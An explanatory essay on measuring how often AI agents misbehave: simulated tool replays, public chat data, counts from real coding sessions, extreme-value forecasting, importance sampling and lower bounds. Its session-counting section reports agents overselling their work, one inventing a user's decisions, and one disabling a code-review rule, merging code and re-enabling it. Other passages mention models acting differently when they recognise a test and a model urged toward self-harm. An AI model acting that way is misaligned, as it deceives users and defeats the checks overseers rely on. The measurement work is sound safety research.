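The top row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked. The zero for SWE-Bench shows that this doesn't mean the model was thinking about whether it was being tested while it worked. The other two rows are better evidence of that, but they miss anything the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Simulated traffic is much closer to real traffic than the tests for scheming are on all three measures, and much closer than SWE-Bench is on the first and third.

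Like other invented tests, the payments tester's reruns may look like a test to the agent, because the inbox holds eight tidy emails and one trap. If that makes the agent more careful, the 30% failure rate from the reruns understates the rate in real use. The tester can check by placing the same forged invoice in a copy of a real inbox, with its owner's permission, and comparing the two rates.

### Replaying agent runs

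The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered single chat replies. An agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, which depend on files, accounts and websites that have changed since the original run. If a company ran an unreleased agent on its live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this problem using about 120,000 runs of coding agents that OpenAI staff had used. A language model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to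 the 50% expected from guessing.

One judge's failure to tell simulated runs from real ones does not establish that agents misbehave equally often in both. OpenAI does report some direct evidence: GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the simulation matched those in its real coding runs "just about, within error bars". For the next model, GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues give forecasts for coding runs but no rates from after the release. The 12 correct predictions out of 13 are therefore evidence about chat, and the method has yet to pass a similar test with agents.

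Simulated tools work best while the new agent's actions stay close to the old agent's. Suppose the old payments agent refused a forged invoice and the new one pays it. The tester can immediately count the payment order as a failure. But the old record contains no bank response to such an order, so the simulator has to invent one. That makes it much harder to establish whether the new agent would then notice its mistake and recall the money.

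### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They had newer OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. When Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic.

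Of the behaviours included in these averages, the six that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Public data may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models, and their ranking agreed with one from Petri on 53 of 55 pairs. They are unsure whether this means that ordinary chats reveal serious misbehaviour or that both rankings mostly reflect the models' general quality.

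### Counting failures in real sessions

Once people are using an agent, testers can count its failures directly. In August 2026, researchers published a count for 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from their own work. They looked for overselling, in which an agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

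In one case of overselling, an agent asked the user questions through a faulty tool, which returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a case of monitor evasion, an agent switched off the rule that someone had to review its code, added the code to the main version of the software, and switched the rule back on.

Both rates describe only these sessions. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a heavy user of coding agents describes problems with overselling, but warns that they are probably more common and more visible in long, unsupervised runs on difficult tasks than in typical use. A public collection of sessions can over-represent such users or leave them out.

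If the 8,600 sessions were independent, the margin of error on 1.9% would be about 0.3 percentage points. But almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without this user, the rate could be closer to 1%, depending on how many of the sessions were theirs.

The rate also depends on how many sessions gave the agent a chance to misbehave. Many coding sessions involve no review, so the agent has no check to evade. If that were true of half the sessions, the rate among the others would be 3.8%, the more useful figure for a company whose agent always works under review. The researchers also warn against comparing models, because people used different models for different tasks.

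An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read the transcripts. Whenever it rated a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued the other side and could overturn the verdict. The researchers used disagreements between the two to improve their instructions. This procedure removes false alarms but can't recover cases that the judge missed. The judge probably missed some, because spotting an omission, such as never starting a required review, requires checking the whole transcript.

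Even small errors by the judge matter at these rates. If it caught half of the severe cases and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of 3.8%. If it caught every severe case but wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true rate would be 0.9%. The payments company has an easier task, since it can ask customers whether they authorised each payment.

Customers can lose money while the company counts failures in real use. The company can limit the damage by starting with a small trial and holding each payment until a person approves it. It would then count the payments that the agent tried to make. But if people stop reading the approval requests carefully, customers are less protected and the count is less accurate.

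### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A trial with no failures may still contain warning signs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 customer emails once each without failing. One of those emails might fool the agent once in 1,000 runs, and a million future emails will probably include some that are much more dangerous.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to make forecasts. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the behaviour. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. With p for the elicitation probability, they give each query a score

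ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For a wide class of distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one query in n scores above ψ, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose one email in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Extending the line through these two points multiplies −ln p by 0.75 each time n grows tenfold.

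| Riskiest email among | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A company could use such forecasts to decide which problems to investigate, but they are too rough to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

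The method assumes that the test queries and the future queries come from the same distribution. If a red team wrote the test emails, the line predicts how dangerous the worst of the red team's next 100,000 emails would be. It doesn't predict what customers will send, and it doesn't account for attackers who change their approach after seeing how the agent responds.

Failure rates also take more work to measure in agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, without generating any responses. An agent can fail in many different ways, so the tester has to run it repeatedly and count the failures. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. They suggest taking fewer samples by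 stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Even then, measuring a probability of 0.1% takes thousands of runs on a single email.

### Making a failure common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates how often an agent fails by using an altered version that fails more often. For each failing run, the tester calculates a weight,

w = (probability of this run with the original model) / (probability of this run with the altered model).

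The estimated failure rate of the original model is the sum of these weights, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs with the altered model fail, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is then

(200 × 0.0005) / 1,000 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. With the original model, the tester would have had a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs.

To calculate a weight, the tester multiplies the ratios for every token the model generated. The tools' responses cancel out as long as the environment responds the same way to both versions. But small differences between the models compound over a long run. If the altered model makes each token in a run just 0.1% more likely, the weight after 10,000 tokens is about 1/22,000. Weights can therefore vary enormously between runs, and a few of them can determine the estimate.

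An altered model's usefulness for measuring rare failures depends on how the tester alters it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates an unsafe version by changing the model's internal activations while it runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this technique reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The technique requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare.

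Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the altered model towards the failure before anyone has seen it happen, using a signal that rises as the failure gets closer. If the failure is deleting a database without permission, the signal could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the training software adjusts the penalty's strength according to how much the weights vary. After training, the tester draws new runs and calculates the estimate.

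Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 rare events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were simple, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately, down to about one in a billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 runs after training gave estimates that were usually within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

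Training takes 38,400 runs for each of these word events, so the method makes sense only for very rare ones. When three words had to appear in a given order, the method needed about 59 times as many runs as plain sampling if the event's probability was 0.26%, but about a thirty-fifth as many if it was about one in a million.

Several obstacles still prevent testers from using this method on the payments agent. The tester needs access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which most companies keep secret. The longest outputs in the experiments had 50 tokens, while agent runs can have millions. The method estimates the failure probability for only one fixed input. It could replace thousands of reruns of one forged invoice, but the company would still have to find out how often such invoices arrive.

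### Routes to failure that the altered model misses

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as the altered agent can produce every failing run that the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original agent makes an unauthorised payment in 1 run in 10,000. Half of these failures happen because an email claims to be urgent, and half because the agent misreads a supplier's name. In the altered agent, training has raised the urgency failure to 20% of runs but reduced the supplier failure to 1 run in a million.

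In a test of 1,000 runs, the altered agent will almost certainly show only urgency failures, giving an estimate of about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. About one such test in 1,000 will include a supplier failure. That failure's weight is 0.00005/0.000001, or 50, so this one run adds 50/1,000, raising the estimate to about 5%, roughly 500 times the true rate. The estimates are correct when averaged over many tests, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

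The tester can't detect this from the runs alone, because the urgency failures may all have similar weights, which would make the estimate look stable. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot tell from the observed weights whether the altered model covers the routes that never appeared. In their experiments, the method saved fewer runs when an event could happen in more ways. For three words in a fixed order, it needed up to 2,090 times fewer runs than plain sampling, not counting training. When the words could come in any order, it needed up to 196 times fewer.

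A red team can help by listing every route to failure it has found, so that the tester can check whether the altered agent fails along each one. If the red team has found the supplier failure but it never appears in the 1,000 runs, the estimate is probably too low. Routes that nobody has found can still be missing from the runs.

### A lower bound on how often a model misbehaves

A tester who can't be sure of covering every route to a failure may still be able to show a minimum rate at which the model fails. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, calls its version the propensity bound. An entry on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

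Bounds of this type usually rely on the fact that the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Suppose every run of an altered model fails, and the weights are 1/1,000 in half the runs and 1/100,000 in the other half. Importance sampling averages the weights and gives a failure rate of about 5 in 10,000. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1 in 10,000, which is lower but less sensitive to a few large weights. If the altered model misses a route to failure, the bound falls further below the true rate but remains a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error.

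Transluce uses the bound to guide a search for situations that bring out a given behaviour. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that it trains "investigator" agents to find them. When the behaviour is very rare, nearly every attempt fails, so the investigator has little to learn from. The bound gives it a score that can improve before the behaviour first appears. One investigator found that a simulated user with depression could get the open model Qwen to recommend self-harm.

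Schwettmann says that such a search shows which situations bring out a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour in real user data where possible, or building realistic simulated users. For the payments agent, the company could calculate a minimum overall failure rate using a propensity bound on one forged invoice instead of the 30% from the reruns, but it would still need to know how often such invoices arrive.
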